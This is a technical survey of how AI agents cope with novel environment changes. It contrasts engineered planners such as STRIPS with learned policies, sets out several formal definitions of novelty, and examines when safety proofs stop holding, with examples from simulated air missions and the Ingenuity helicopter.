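# Robustness of AI agents to novelty: engineered knowledge and learned models when the environment changes

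## Agents, their models, and environments that change

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include warehouse robots, game-playing programs and software assistants that operate a computer for someone. To act sensibly, an agent needs a model of its environment, meaning some information about what the environment contains and what the agent's actions will do. Robustness to novelty is the agent's ability to keep performing, or to recover, when the environment changes in a way that invalidates an assumption behind its behaviour.

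Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an unmanned underwater vehicle designed for shallow coastal water. In a new region, kelp may foul its propellers and currents may drag it off course, and near a volcanic vent the water's chemistry may degrade its batteries. Langley wrote that AI research had two established ways to give such a vehicle expertise, hand-written knowledge bases and learning from large training sets, and that neither worked once that expertise proved incomplete or wrong. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, make the same distinction between engineered and learned models. An engineered model is knowledge of the environment that people wrote into the agent, such as rules or equations of motion, while a learned model is what the agent acquires through training on data or experience.

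### A robot, a box and a door

A much smaller example than the submarine shows how the two work. A robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and a door, D1, joins the rooms. The robot has to bring the box to R1. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) used this task to explain STRIPS, a planning program for a real mobile robot at Stanford Research Institute. Now suppose somebody locks D1.

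Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard vocabulary for such problems, which comes from reinforcement learning. The agent is the decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means which rooms the robot and the box are in. An action is a choice open to the agent, such as going through D1. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

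The environment's dynamics are a set of transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The probability of reaching R2 from R1 by going through D1 is 1 while D1 is unlocked, or slightly less if the wheels sometimes slip, and 0 once D1 is locked. A transition model is the agent's representation of these probabilities, and it can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Murphy's overview of the field, notes that the agent usually does not know the environment's true transition function.

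Two details of this framework matter for novelty. First, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and that normally includes a robot's own motors and sensors. A worn motor is therefore a change in the environment, just as a locked door is. Second, the Markov property requires the state to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A state that records only two locations meets this requirement as long as D1 never locks. If D1 is sometimes locked and sometimes unlocked, the same action in the same state leads to different results, and nothing in the agent's description of the world accounts for the difference.

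### How an engineered agent works

Engineers supply STRIPS with planning operators, and it does not learn for itself how things such as doors work. Each operator describes one action by its preconditions (what must be true before the action) and its effects (the facts the action makes true or false).

| Operator | Preconditions | Facts it deletes | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d, x, y) | The robot is in x; door d connects x and y | The robot's old location | The robot is in y |
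| PUSHTHRU(b, d, x, y) | The robot and object b are in x; door d connects x and y | The old locations of the robot and b | The robot and b are in y |

Given these, the planner searches for a sequence of operators that turns the initial description of the world into one where the goal holds. In the example of Fikes and colleagues, it works backwards from the goal, which is a box in R1. The goal does not follow from the initial facts, so STRIPS looks for an operator whose added facts would supply it and finds PUSHTHRU. That operator requires the robot and the box to be together in a room connected to R1. The box is in R2, which D1 connects to R1, so the only missing fact is that the robot is in R2. GOTHRU supplies that fact, and its preconditions already hold. In the finished plan, the robot goes through D1 from R1 to R2, then pushes the box through D1 from R2 to R1.

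STRIPS does its whole search in descriptions of the world, before the robot moves. To keep the search manageable, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) adopts a convention for the frame problem, the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged. Its operators name only the relations that an action changes, and the planner assumes that all others stay as they were. An earlier system by Green needed explicit axioms for the unchanged relations, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves.

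No precondition in the table mentions a lock. If D1 is locked, the robot drives at the door and remains in R1. A second program, PLANEX, supervises execution by checking which part of the plan the current facts support. The robot is still in R1, the box is still in R2 and D1 still connects them, so PLANEX would treat the whole plan as still applicable. Calling STRIPS again would produce the same two steps. PLANEX can take advantage of some surprises. In an imaginary scenario from the 1972 paper, the robot sets out to push a box under a window and finds another box already there, and PLANEX accepts it as a substitute and continues. The operators' vocabulary can express that surprise because it covers boxes and their positions, but it doesn't cover locks.

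### How a trained agent works

Reinforcement learning starts from the other end. The robot receives no operators, only a reward, say 1 when the box arrives in R1 and 0 at every other step. It tries actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

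G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's overview, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Maximising the return therefore favours the shorter route.

Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the return the agent can expect from each state. In the simplest method, the agent keeps an average of the returns that followed each state it has visited. The average converges on the true value as the number of visits grows, but a state the agent has never visited has no average. Larger problems have too many states to store an average for each, so designers use a function with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, and the algorithm changes the parameters after each batch of experience. The network returns a number for every input, including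 situations that never occurred in training, and an observer cannot tell from the number alone whether the situation occurred in training.

After enough attempts, the robot heads for D1, goes through and pushes the box back. It may do this without having learned a separate transition model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as model-free learning, where the agent learns the best action for each state directly from interaction. In model-based learning, the agent also uses its experience to estimate the transitions and rewards, and plans with those estimates.

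The difference may be smaller than the names suggest. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The model can be recovered from the agent's policy, even if nobody designed the agent to have one. The proof covers environments that the agent observes fully, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to the conditions in its title and to less general agents. In both cases the model describes the environment in which the agent performs well, which for a robot trained with D1 unlocked is a building where that door is unlocked.

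### Language-model agents

A language-model agent gets most of its knowledge from a different source, the internet text used to train the large language model at its core. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in this text. Developers then fine-tune it and apply reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting model in the terms above, as a policy whose actions are candidate tokens. In an agent, some tokens form commands that surrounding software carries out.

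Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the text used to train language models contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it can teach a model several things. For example, predicting how a sentence continues after "the door was locked, so she" is practice in choosing actions, and predicting what follows "he turned the key and" is practice in transition modelling. A language-model agent in charge of the fetching robot would therefore start with a good deal of information about locks and keys, but its only information about this building would come from its instructions and observations.

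An agent can use those observations to adapt without changing its parameters. Zhu defines a policy over the task and the whole history of observations and actions in an episode, because past transitions help to identify an unfamiliar environment. An agent whose history includes "D1 did not open" can therefore choose differently at the next step. This holds for any policy that takes the history as input, but a language model has far more background knowledge for interpreting that history than a network trained only to move boxes.

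### The closed-world assumption

The planner and the trained robot both fail at the locked door because each treats its knowledge as complete. Logicians call a precise version of this the closed-world assumption, under which a basic positive fact is treated as false whenever the database yields no proof of it. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline database that lists flights and the cities they connect. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect them. Without the closed-world assumption, the missing entry would show only that the database does not prove the connection.

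Assuming that unstated facts are false keeps descriptions short. Reiter gives the example of a school with four teachers and three students, where four facts record who teaches whom and another eight would be needed to record who does not. In larger domains, negative facts outnumber positive ones much more heavily. But the shortcut, as Reiter noted, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Robot planners still use it. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the planner describes a state by the facts that hold and assumes all others are false.

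Reiter's rule settles missing facts, such as a missing flight, about relations that the database already contains. The locked door is a deeper gap, because STRIPS has no relation for "locked" and so there is no fact for the rule to settle. Research on novelty usually uses "closed world" in a wider sense that covers concepts as well as facts. *NovelGym* (2024), which presents a test environment for open-world agents, describes closed worlds as those in which agents know all task-relevant concepts in advance.

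According to Chadwick and colleagues, an engineered agent's model contains only the aspects of the environment that its engineers knew about and considered important. They give the example of a simulated air mission against a site defended by surface-to-air missiles. The missiles' range is constant in the original scenario. When the range increases, the agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are shot down.

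A trained agent's closed-world assumption comes from its training data. Training optimises the policy's expected reward over the environments and tasks in that data. If D1 is never locked there, a locked D1 has probability zero. Two policies that differ only at the locked door, where one looks for a key and the other pushes forever, therefore earn exactly the same score, and the objective does not favour either. What the robot does at the door then depends on how its network happens to generalise.

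A language-model agent also has a closed world, but its limits are harder to find because few people could list what internet-scale text leaves out. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, an overview that draws heavily on a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) define the problem as sudden changes that violate the designer's explicit or implicit assumptions or that fall outside the training data. This definition is broad enough to cover all three cases.

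### Most agents mix the two

Few working agents are purely engineered or purely learned. In Li and colleagues' study, a robot has to cross a row of cells and switch on a light at the far end, but its planner does not model the doors in the way. The hand-written Move operator requires the robot to be in the current cell and the target cell to be adjacent. When a move does not have its expected effect, the agent registers that it is stuck, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. The policy has one extra action, CallPlanner, which returns control to the planner once the door is open. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) similarly combines a planner with a reinforcement learner that starts when the plan reaches an impasse.

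Even an agent that looks entirely learned has engineered parts, because people choose its states, actions and rewards. Sutton and Barto call this choice more art than science. If a designer gives the fetching robot a state with only two entries, its own room and the box's room, training cannot make its policy respond directly to the lock. Symbolic models, meanwhile, can be learned. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) presents WorldCloner, an agent that learns a symbolic transition model from its own observations. "Symbolic" describes a model's form rather than its origin, but it is easy to confuse with "engineered" because for decades symbolic models were usually engineered.

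Combining engineered and learned components reflects trade-offs between them. Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, observes that hand-built tabular encodings of real systems can take significant human effort and are too rigid to represent most forms of novelty. Training from raw observations avoids much of that effort, but researchers have found that some of the resulting systems are vulnerable to unexpected inputs. A designer can use each approach where it works best, but the combined agent then depends on both sets of assumptions. The contrast between engineered and learned knowledge is therefore more often between components than between whole agents. When an agent fails after a change, it is useful to identify which component relied on an assumption that no longer holds.

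Some changes to an agent's environment will always fall outside what its design and training covered, such as someone locking a door that used to be open. How do engineered and learned components each respond to such changes? What does built-in knowledge guarantee about the agent's behaviour, and in which environments? How can anyone measure robustness to a change that, by definition, nobody prepared the agent for?

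## What counts as novelty

The fetching robot fails when D1 is locked because its builders assumed, without writing it down, that doors open. DARPA based its definition of novelty on such assumptions in SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022) quote the programme's announcement, which uses "novelty" for situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions".

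Definitions of novelty differ on whose assumptions count. *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a test environment for physical reasoning, refers to assumptions in the agent's model of the world, while Holder and colleagues refer to the designer's assumptions. The two can differ. For example, a designer may know that doors have locks but train a robot only in buildings where every door is open. A locked door is then consistent with what the designer believed, but the robot's policy fails when it meets one. To cover both cases, a novelty can be defined as a change in the environment that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, on which an agent's behaviour depends.

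This definition is easy to apply after an agent has failed but much less useful beforehand, because nobody can list their unstated assumptions. It also gives no measure of how large a novelty is. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by describing how environments can change and by defining functions that test whether a situation is novel.

### Transformations of the environment

Langley describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints on what can happen. A novelty is then a transformation of some part of this description:

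- **Spatio-temporal transformations** alter the extent of the space or the way a property varies across it. Water that had the same viscosity everywhere may become thicker in some places.
- **Structural transformations** add or remove categories of object, or give objects new attributes. They can also alter what other agents believe, such as who is an ally.
- **Process transformations** add, remove or alter mechanisms. Langley's examples include hailstorms, a new ability to jump and a blind spot in perception.
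- **Constraint transformations** change natural laws, agents' goals or social norms, such as the rules of a race.

The locked door combines two of these, since doors gain an attribute and passing through them now requires a condition to be met. Langley keeps the description of the environment separate from the agent's model, so an experimenter can describe a change without knowing what that model contains. Langley did not propose a formal language for these descriptions, though a full theory would need one.

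*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) introduces T-SAL, a language for describing two kinds of transformation. T-SAL builds on the standard notation for planning problems, which was inspired by STRIPS. R-transformations change the environment's dynamics, while T-transformations change the generator that draws starting situations and scores performance. If doors in a robot's world never had locks and now they do, that is an R-transformation. If the dynamics always included locks but every task began with the doors unlocked, then starting some tasks with a locked door is a T-transformation. The robot gets stuck in the same way in both cases.

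### World, observation and agent novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define functions that test whether a situation is novel, instead of listing transformations. Their example is CartPole, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright.

| Part of the framework | What it is | In CartPole |
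|---|---|---|
| World space, W | The possible states of the world, including parts the agent cannot perceive | Gravity, masses, pole length, push strength, any sideways force, positions and speeds |
| Observation space, O | The possible inputs to the agent, with no more dimensions than W | Cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity |
| Perceptual operator, P | Turns a world state into an observation, x = P(w); it lies outside the agent and can change over time | Passes on those four numbers and drops the rest |
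| Agent state space, S | The agent's possible internal states, of which a subset N (possibly empty) means "this is novel" | The physical values the agent uses in its simulations, and the weights it uses to compare outcomes |
| State recognition function, f | Turns an observation and the current internal state into a new internal state and an action | Simulates a push each way and picks the better one |
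| Experience, E | All world states so far, whether or not the agent remembers them | Every state since the start |
| Dissimilarity functions, D_w and D_o | How much two world states differ for the purposes of the task, in full (D_w) or as observed (D_o) | The average squared gap between the next states that the old and new physics produce |
| Thresholds, δ_w and δ_o | The largest dissimilarity that still counts as "the same" | Depend on the requirements of the task or user |
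| Regret functions, R_w, R_o and R_f | How much worse an action was than the best one, judged in world, observation or agent space | 1 if the agent's push lets the pole or cart pass its limit and the best push would not, otherwise 0 |

From these parts come three primary definitions. A new world state w′ is:

- a **world novelty** if min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taking the minimum over all w in E;
- an **observation novelty** if min D_o(w, w′) > δ_o, over the same states;
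- an **agent novelty** if f cannot match the observation P(w′) to any internal state, or matches it to one in N.

An agent that confidently mistakes a new thing for a familiar one therefore has no agent novelty. Whether the locked door is an observation novelty depends on the choice of D_o. Locking the door doesn't change the reading "robot in R1, box in R2", so a function that compares single readings gives zero. A function that compares what follows an action, like the one for CartPole, gives a nonzero value as soon as the robot tries to drive through the door.

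Combining the three definitions with regret yields further kinds.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty together | A robot sees its first padlock and flags it |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | CartPole gains a second, unseen cart that touches nothing |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | A transmission glitch distorts a familiar scene |
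| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | Gravity changes and the agent keeps its old value |
| Managed | World novelty with almost no regret | The same change of gravity, if the pole stays up |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | An invisible pendulum sometimes hits the pole, and no observation could have warned the agent |

"Nuisance" here describes cases where a judge who knows the whole world and a judge limited to the observations would disagree about how badly the agent acted. The term does not mean "trivial", and Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid these cases or account for them. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) uses the same definition and applies the framework to reading handwriting, where world novelties include unfamiliar characters, writers and backgrounds.

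The CartPole experiments show why regret has to be separate from dissimilarity. Boult and colleagues tested a near-optimal fixed agent in worlds whose physics differed from the values in its simulations. Within reasonable limits, changing gravity or the strength of the agent's pushes did not lower its performance, even though changing the push strength made its predictions steadily worse. A sideways force on the cart did lower performance, because it changes which push is correct. Once that force exceeded the strength of the agent's pushes, no agent could have kept the pole up.

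The framework is exact only after someone has chosen the functions and thresholds, and each choice produces a different theory of novelty. Two laboratories can therefore classify the same event differently without either making a mistake. Boult and colleagues still see an advantage over approaches like Langley's. They argue that any list of worlds and transformations between them is itself a closed world, so a theory that generates novelties must be incomplete. The objection is fair, but it partly applies to their own framework, because an experimenter also has to specify W, and a dissimilarity function cannot measure a difference in something that W leaves out.

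### Eight types of novelty

SAIL-ON also sorted novelties by the part of the environment they affect. The scheme started with nine types and ended with eight, and an intermediate version had "rules" in place of "environment". Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess.

| Type | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
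| Agents | Other entities that have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's |
| Environment | Elements that do not depend on a particular entity | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
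| Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| Events | Series of state changes that do not each result directly from an agent's choice | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The types in SAIL-ON's hierarchy are not in order of difficulty. Molineaux and colleagues keep the name "hierarchy" only for historical reasons and note that every level can produce novelties of varying difficulty, although the later ones may require more sophisticated models of the world. For example, a slower opponent (the third type) would trouble few chess programs, while extra columns (the first type) would stop a program built around an eight-by-eight board from playing at all. An early description of SAIL-ON did tentatively rank the original nine types, and Langley used it to form a hypothesis for experiments to test, that agents would recover more easily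 from changes to structures than from changes to processes.

The types also overlap. In the air-mission example of Chadwick and colleagues, a missile launcher that becomes mobile is a novelty of action, but if it also moves towards the jet, it is a novelty of interaction. Molineaux and colleagues wrote a formal test for each type because, they say, research groups applied the informal definitions by different standards. Under these tests, a relation novelty must concern a relationship that involves at least two entities and that no action changes. A lock on D1 would pass the test for an object novelty, because it gives doors a new property that appears in an action's preconditions.

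### Noise, anomalies, shifts and attacks

Of the several ideas that are easily confused with novelty, noise is the closest. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, gives the example of pointing a telescope at the predicted position of a planet. If the light is centred on the right spot but more spread out than expected, the observation is noisy and the telescope may need better focus, but if the centre is somewhere else, the model of the planet's motion needs a structural change. For the fetching robot, a wheel that occasionally slips is noise, whereas a door that no longer opens is a novelty.

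An anomaly or outlier lies far from the rest of the data, but it may be familiar. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far above everyone else's but not surprising. Surprise differs from both novelty and anomaly because it depends on context. Alspector's example is a live fish in a desert, which would surprise even someone who has seen many fish.

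Distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the data between training and use. For a system that assigns a label y to an input x, Liu and colleagues distinguish three forms:

- In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
- In **prior probability shift**, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same.
- In **concept drift**, P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same.

They reserve "novelty" for instances that fit no known class, though they add that the boundary depends on the application. For example, if a classifier that has seen dogs and chickens can label its first tiger "animal", the tiger fits a known class. Boult and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts a change in probabilities as a possible world novelty even if no new object appears. Under the definition based on assumptions, such a change is a novelty whenever the agent's behaviour relied on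 the old probabilities. For example, a delivery robot that plans its charging stops around a five per cent chance of finding a door locked has a problem if the chance rises to sixty per cent.

Research on novelty usually concerns sudden change. Langley, like Holder and colleagues, restricts open-world learning to sudden, unannounced changes that degrade performance, because slow changes leave time to retrain. A motor that wears out over two years can still be a novelty, because it can violate an assumption, but the agent doesn't have to respond as quickly.

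An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen because the agent handles it badly. Holder and colleagues include such attacks among their examples of open-world problems, citing a cyclic style of play that defeats strong Go programs. The board and rules stay the same, but the opponent plays differently from those in the program's training. Adversarial inputs can therefore be novelties. However, because they are chosen to exploit a weakness, an agent's failure on them is weak evidence of how it would handle changes that nobody designed to defeat it.

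### Hard cases

Chadwick and colleagues describe an agent whose model gives enemy missiles a maximum range of 50 km. The agent then encounters one that flies 51 km. They consider this difference technically novel if the agent cannot derive small variations itself, but probably harmless. They suggest it might be what Boult and colleagues call a nuisance novelty.

Under the formal definitions, how the missile is classified depends on the details. If the threshold for a difference in range is 2 km, the missile is not a novelty. If the threshold is lower and the aircraft never comes within 60 km of the launcher, the missile is a managed novelty, because it does not worsen the outcome. If the planned route instead passes the launcher at 50.5 km, the missile can reach the aircraft. World regret is then high, because a wider route would have been safe, but observation regret may be close to zero,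 because the agent had observed nothing that favoured a wider route. That makes the missile a nuisance novelty in the strict sense, so the label fits this dangerous case better than the harmless one.

The definitions also disagree about changes that an agent cannot sense. Boult and colleagues count the unseen second cart in CartPole as a world novelty, but it violates no assumption that the agent's behaviour depends on. A sideways force is also invisible, but the agent's behaviour depends on its absence, and the agent can infer the force from the cart's motion. The longer-range missile is an intermediate case, because its first perceptible effect may be the loss of an aircraft. The agent's behaviour depended on the old range, so the change is a novelty even if the agent never works out what happened.

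Researchers differ on whether to consider changes that make the task easier. Langley's problem statement excludes them by requiring that performance degrade. Chadwick and colleagues accept them as novelties but set them aside as unimportant for their purposes. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, include them, and want agents to work out whether a novelty is beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant. In their example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world gathers wood to craft a pogo stick, and an axe appears that yields more logs per tree. A fixed agent that walks past the axe performs as well as before. Regret can capture the missed opportunity, because it compares the agent with the best possible action in the new world, but only if the score rewards efficiency. If the score records only whether the agent made the pogo stick,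 ignoring the axe does not increase regret.

A change can break one strategy but not another. Swapping the rooks and bishops would make a chess program's memorised openings useless, but a program that searches ahead from the current position could keep playing. Changing a game's payoffs without changing which choices are best also affects some strategies and not others. Holder and colleagues report that some SAIL-ON agents were resilient without adapting, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. If a novelty is a violated assumption, the swapped pieces are a novelty only for the program that relies on memorised openings.

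### Whether novelty needs an agent

Molineaux and colleagues object to that conclusion for a practical reason. If novelty depends on an agent's experience, researchers can compare two agents on the same novelty only if both have had identical experience, which an engineered planner and a trained policy never have. They therefore define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent acts in them or when. Anyone can then reproduce the change and test any agent on it.

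Muhammad and colleagues argue the opposite, that nothing in the world is novel in itself. Something remains novel to an agent that forms no memory of it, however often the agent encounters it. They also do not count something as novel if the agent has never encountered it but could derive it from what it already knows, unless the derivation would take impractically long.

Alspector proposes an agent-relative measure of novelty called the representation edit distance, which is how much an agent's representation has to change before the agent performs acceptably again. Alspector also proposes that this distance predicts how hard it will be to adapt. To handle the locked door, STRIPS would need a new relation for "locked", extra preconditions on both its operators and a new operator for unlocking, whereas a planner that already modelled locks would need to change only one fact. The ideal version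 of the measure uses the length of the shortest program that turns the old solution into the new one. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so Alspector suggests approximations and illustrates them with hypothetical examples instead of experiments.

Both views have merit because they address different questions. An experimenter needs a description of the change that is the same for every agent, but that description cannot establish whether the change matters to any of them. The two views also overlap in practice. T-SAL's formal test for action novelty takes the type of the agent under study as an input because it counts only changes to what others do. The CartPole dissimilarity function relies on a reference agent that was optimal in the original environment. An experimenter can sensibly specify the change in terms of the environment and then check, for each agent, whether the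 change violates one of its assumptions. Some experimenters instead derive the change from one agent's successful runs, so even the specification depends on that agent.

### Identifying the unknown

In *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) examine how many observations an agent needs before it can conclude that something is unknown to it. They replace the three spaces of Boult and colleagues with one general template, which consists of a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of observations. Theorists can use as many copies of this template as they need, for instance one for the world and one for the agent. An event is novel relative to a set of things known at a given time if it is not in that set.

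The agent identifies novelty by ruling out every hypothesis it has. When the observations are exact, this is like checking a word against a list, where a single wrong letter eliminates an entry and the word is unknown once no entry is left. If the list is finite, the check always ends. When the observations are random, no single one settles the matter, so Prijatelj and colleagues use typical sets from information theory. For a process X with entropy rate H(X), the average information per observation, a sequence of L observations is typical if its probability lies between

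2^(−L(H(X) + ε)) and 2^(−L(H(X) − ε)),

where ε is the tolerance. An agent concludes that it faces something unknown when the sequence is atypical for every hypothesis.

Suppose the fetching robot has two hypotheses about why it sometimes fails to get through D1. Either its wheels slip on 1% of attempts, or they slip on 5%. Someone locks the door, and the robot fails ten times in a row. Under the 5% hypothesis, ten attempts should carry about 3 bits of information, but this sequence carries 43. Under the 1% hypothesis, they should carry 0.8 bits, but the sequence carries 66, so both hypotheses fail by a wide margin. A thousand passes without a slip would also count against both, because that sequence would be too probable under each and would carry less information than expected.

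A robot that only compared its hypotheses with each other, and began by considering them equally likely, would instead become nearly certain of something false, because Bayes' rule would now favour the 5% hypothesis by almost ten million to one. Statisticians call such a set of hypotheses misspecified, meaning that none of them adequately describes the process behind the data. This is a precise version of the closed-world problem, and checking for typicality is a way to notice it.

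The method has limits that matter for agents. It cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same observations, so it cannot detect imperceptible novelties. It needs a warm-up period because a few observations give a poor estimate of the true process. The proofs for random data assume stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay constant and can be estimated from a single long run, so they cover a door that someone locks partway through a run only if the robot starts counting from that moment. Prijatelj and colleagues concentrate on a learner whose actions do not affect what it observes. Their theory covers only how to identify novelty and leaves for later work how an agent that has ruled out all its hypotheses should learn a new one.

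## What built-in knowledge guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Engineered models have one advantage that no amount of testing provides. When engineers write down how an environment works, they can sometimes prove how an agent will behave in it, even in situations that nobody has tried. Trusting a real agent because of such a proof involves an argument from two premises to a conclusion:

1. The proof: in model M, the agent always behaves safely (or always completes its task).
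2. The coverage premise: M includes everything that the real environment can do.
3. The conclusion: in the real environment, the agent always behaves safely (or always completes its task).

Novelty undermines only the coverage premise. After somebody locks D1, the two-step plan still brings the box to R1 in the STRIPS model, because doors in that model have no locks. Similarly, a tool that aims projectiles with built-in equations of motion misses when gravity points upwards, although its calculations remain correct for normal gravity. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem in either case, because the proof is only about M. Detecting that coverage has failed requires observing the environment.

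Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give an example of such a proof for a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The theorem has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe,

which means that if Init holds at the start, Safe holds however many times the controller acts and the train moves. The parts are:

- **Init:** x + v²/2B ≤ e. A train at position x with speed v can still stop in time by braking at rate B.
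- **Ctrl:** The controller may always brake. It may accelerate at rate A only if x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e, which leaves room to accelerate for T seconds, the longest time until its next decision, and then brake.
- **Plant:** The train follows the equations of motion.
- **Safe:** x ≤ e.

The proof shows that the inequality in Init stays true after every cycle, whether the train brakes or accelerates with permission. It covers every speed, every distance and any number of decisions, which no set of test runs could do.

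Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s, 250 m from e, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s. Accelerating for a second and then stopping takes about 230 m, so the controller may accelerate. If wet leaves have reduced the actual braking rate to 0.8 m/s², the same manoeuvre takes about 283 m and the train overruns e by 33 m. The theorem is still true, but it assumes a braking rate of 1 m/s², which this train can no longer achieve.

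### When a safety proof carries over

An inaccurate model M can still support a safety proof if it over-approximates the environment, which means that whenever an action can really lead from state s to state s′, M allows that transition. Every sequence of events that can really happen is then possible in M, so if no sequence in M contains anything unsafe, no real sequence does either. M may also allow things that never happen, which make the proof harder to find but don't make it wrong.

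The STRIPS operator GOTHRU has only one outcome, in which the robot reaches the next room, so it does not over-approximate a building with locks. Engineers could add a second outcome in which the robot stays where it is. They could then still prove that the robot never leaves R1 and R2, but not that it delivers the box, because the new model includes a sequence in which the door never opens. To prove delivery, they would have to assume that the door eventually opens, and that assumption could also be wrong.

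*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a corresponding definition for models with probabilities. An interval model gives each transition a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5% for a slipping wheel, and covers the real environment if every true probability lies within its range.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) divides the states and control inputs of a robot navigating unknown territory into a grid and over-approximates its motion. The safety rate was 100%, as the method guarantees. The robot did not know in advance where the obstacles were, but the guarantee depended on the obstacles staying still.

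### Scenario Zero

In Scenario Zero, a simulated air mission by Chadwick and colleagues, a jet must destroy a defended ammunition store. If the agent's engineers assume that the missiles reach at most 50 km, and keep the jet at least 52 km from the launcher, the safety proof is a single subtraction. Its coverage premise is the assumption about the missiles' range.

Chadwick and colleagues propose three normal distributions for the missile's range after a novelty, one for each level of difficulty. If the range has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that a 52 km standoff exceeds it is Φ((52 − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

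| Level | Mean and standard deviation of range | Probability that 52 km is enough | Standoff needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 km, 2 km | 0.84 | 54.7 km |
| Medium | 55 km, 2.5 km | 0.12 | 60.8 km |
| Hard | 60 km, 3 km | 0.004 | 67.0 km |

These probabilities apply to which missile the enemy has, not to each flight separately. If the enemy acquires a missile from the hard distribution and keeps it, there is a 99.6% chance that every jet on the 52 km route flies within its range. Repeating the mission does not average out the risk, and Chadwick and colleagues' agent kept sending aircraft and losing them.

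*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, a follow-up by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2024), reports results for a planner with a fixed model. Before the missile's range increased, the planner destroyed its target in 100% of missions and 100% of its aircraft survived. Afterwards, both figures were 0%. When the target became harder to destroy instead, the planner again destroyed no targets, but all its aircraft survived. When one model supports several guarantees, a novelty may therefore break the guarantee of success but not the guarantee of safety.

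### Two cases outside simulation

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter estimated its motion on Mars by tracking features of the ground with a downward-facing camera. According to a December 2024 account by the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, engineers designed this system for flat ground with plenty of texture. They planned up to five flights, but Ingenuity flew 72 times and eventually reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. About 20 seconds into its last flight, in January 2024, the system could not find enough features to track. In the investigators' most likely scenario, the resulting errors made the helicopter land on a slope with too much sideways speed, and the loads from the impact broke its rotor blades.

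The case involves a design assumption rather than a formal proof, but it shows that the coverage premise also applies to the agent's estimate of its own state, which is easy to overlook. The helicopter's flight dynamics had not changed, but its state estimate was wrong, and a model of the dynamics is little help to an agent that applies it to the wrong speed. The assumption was reasonable for the planned mission. It failed because the helicopter outlived that mission and moved on to different ground.

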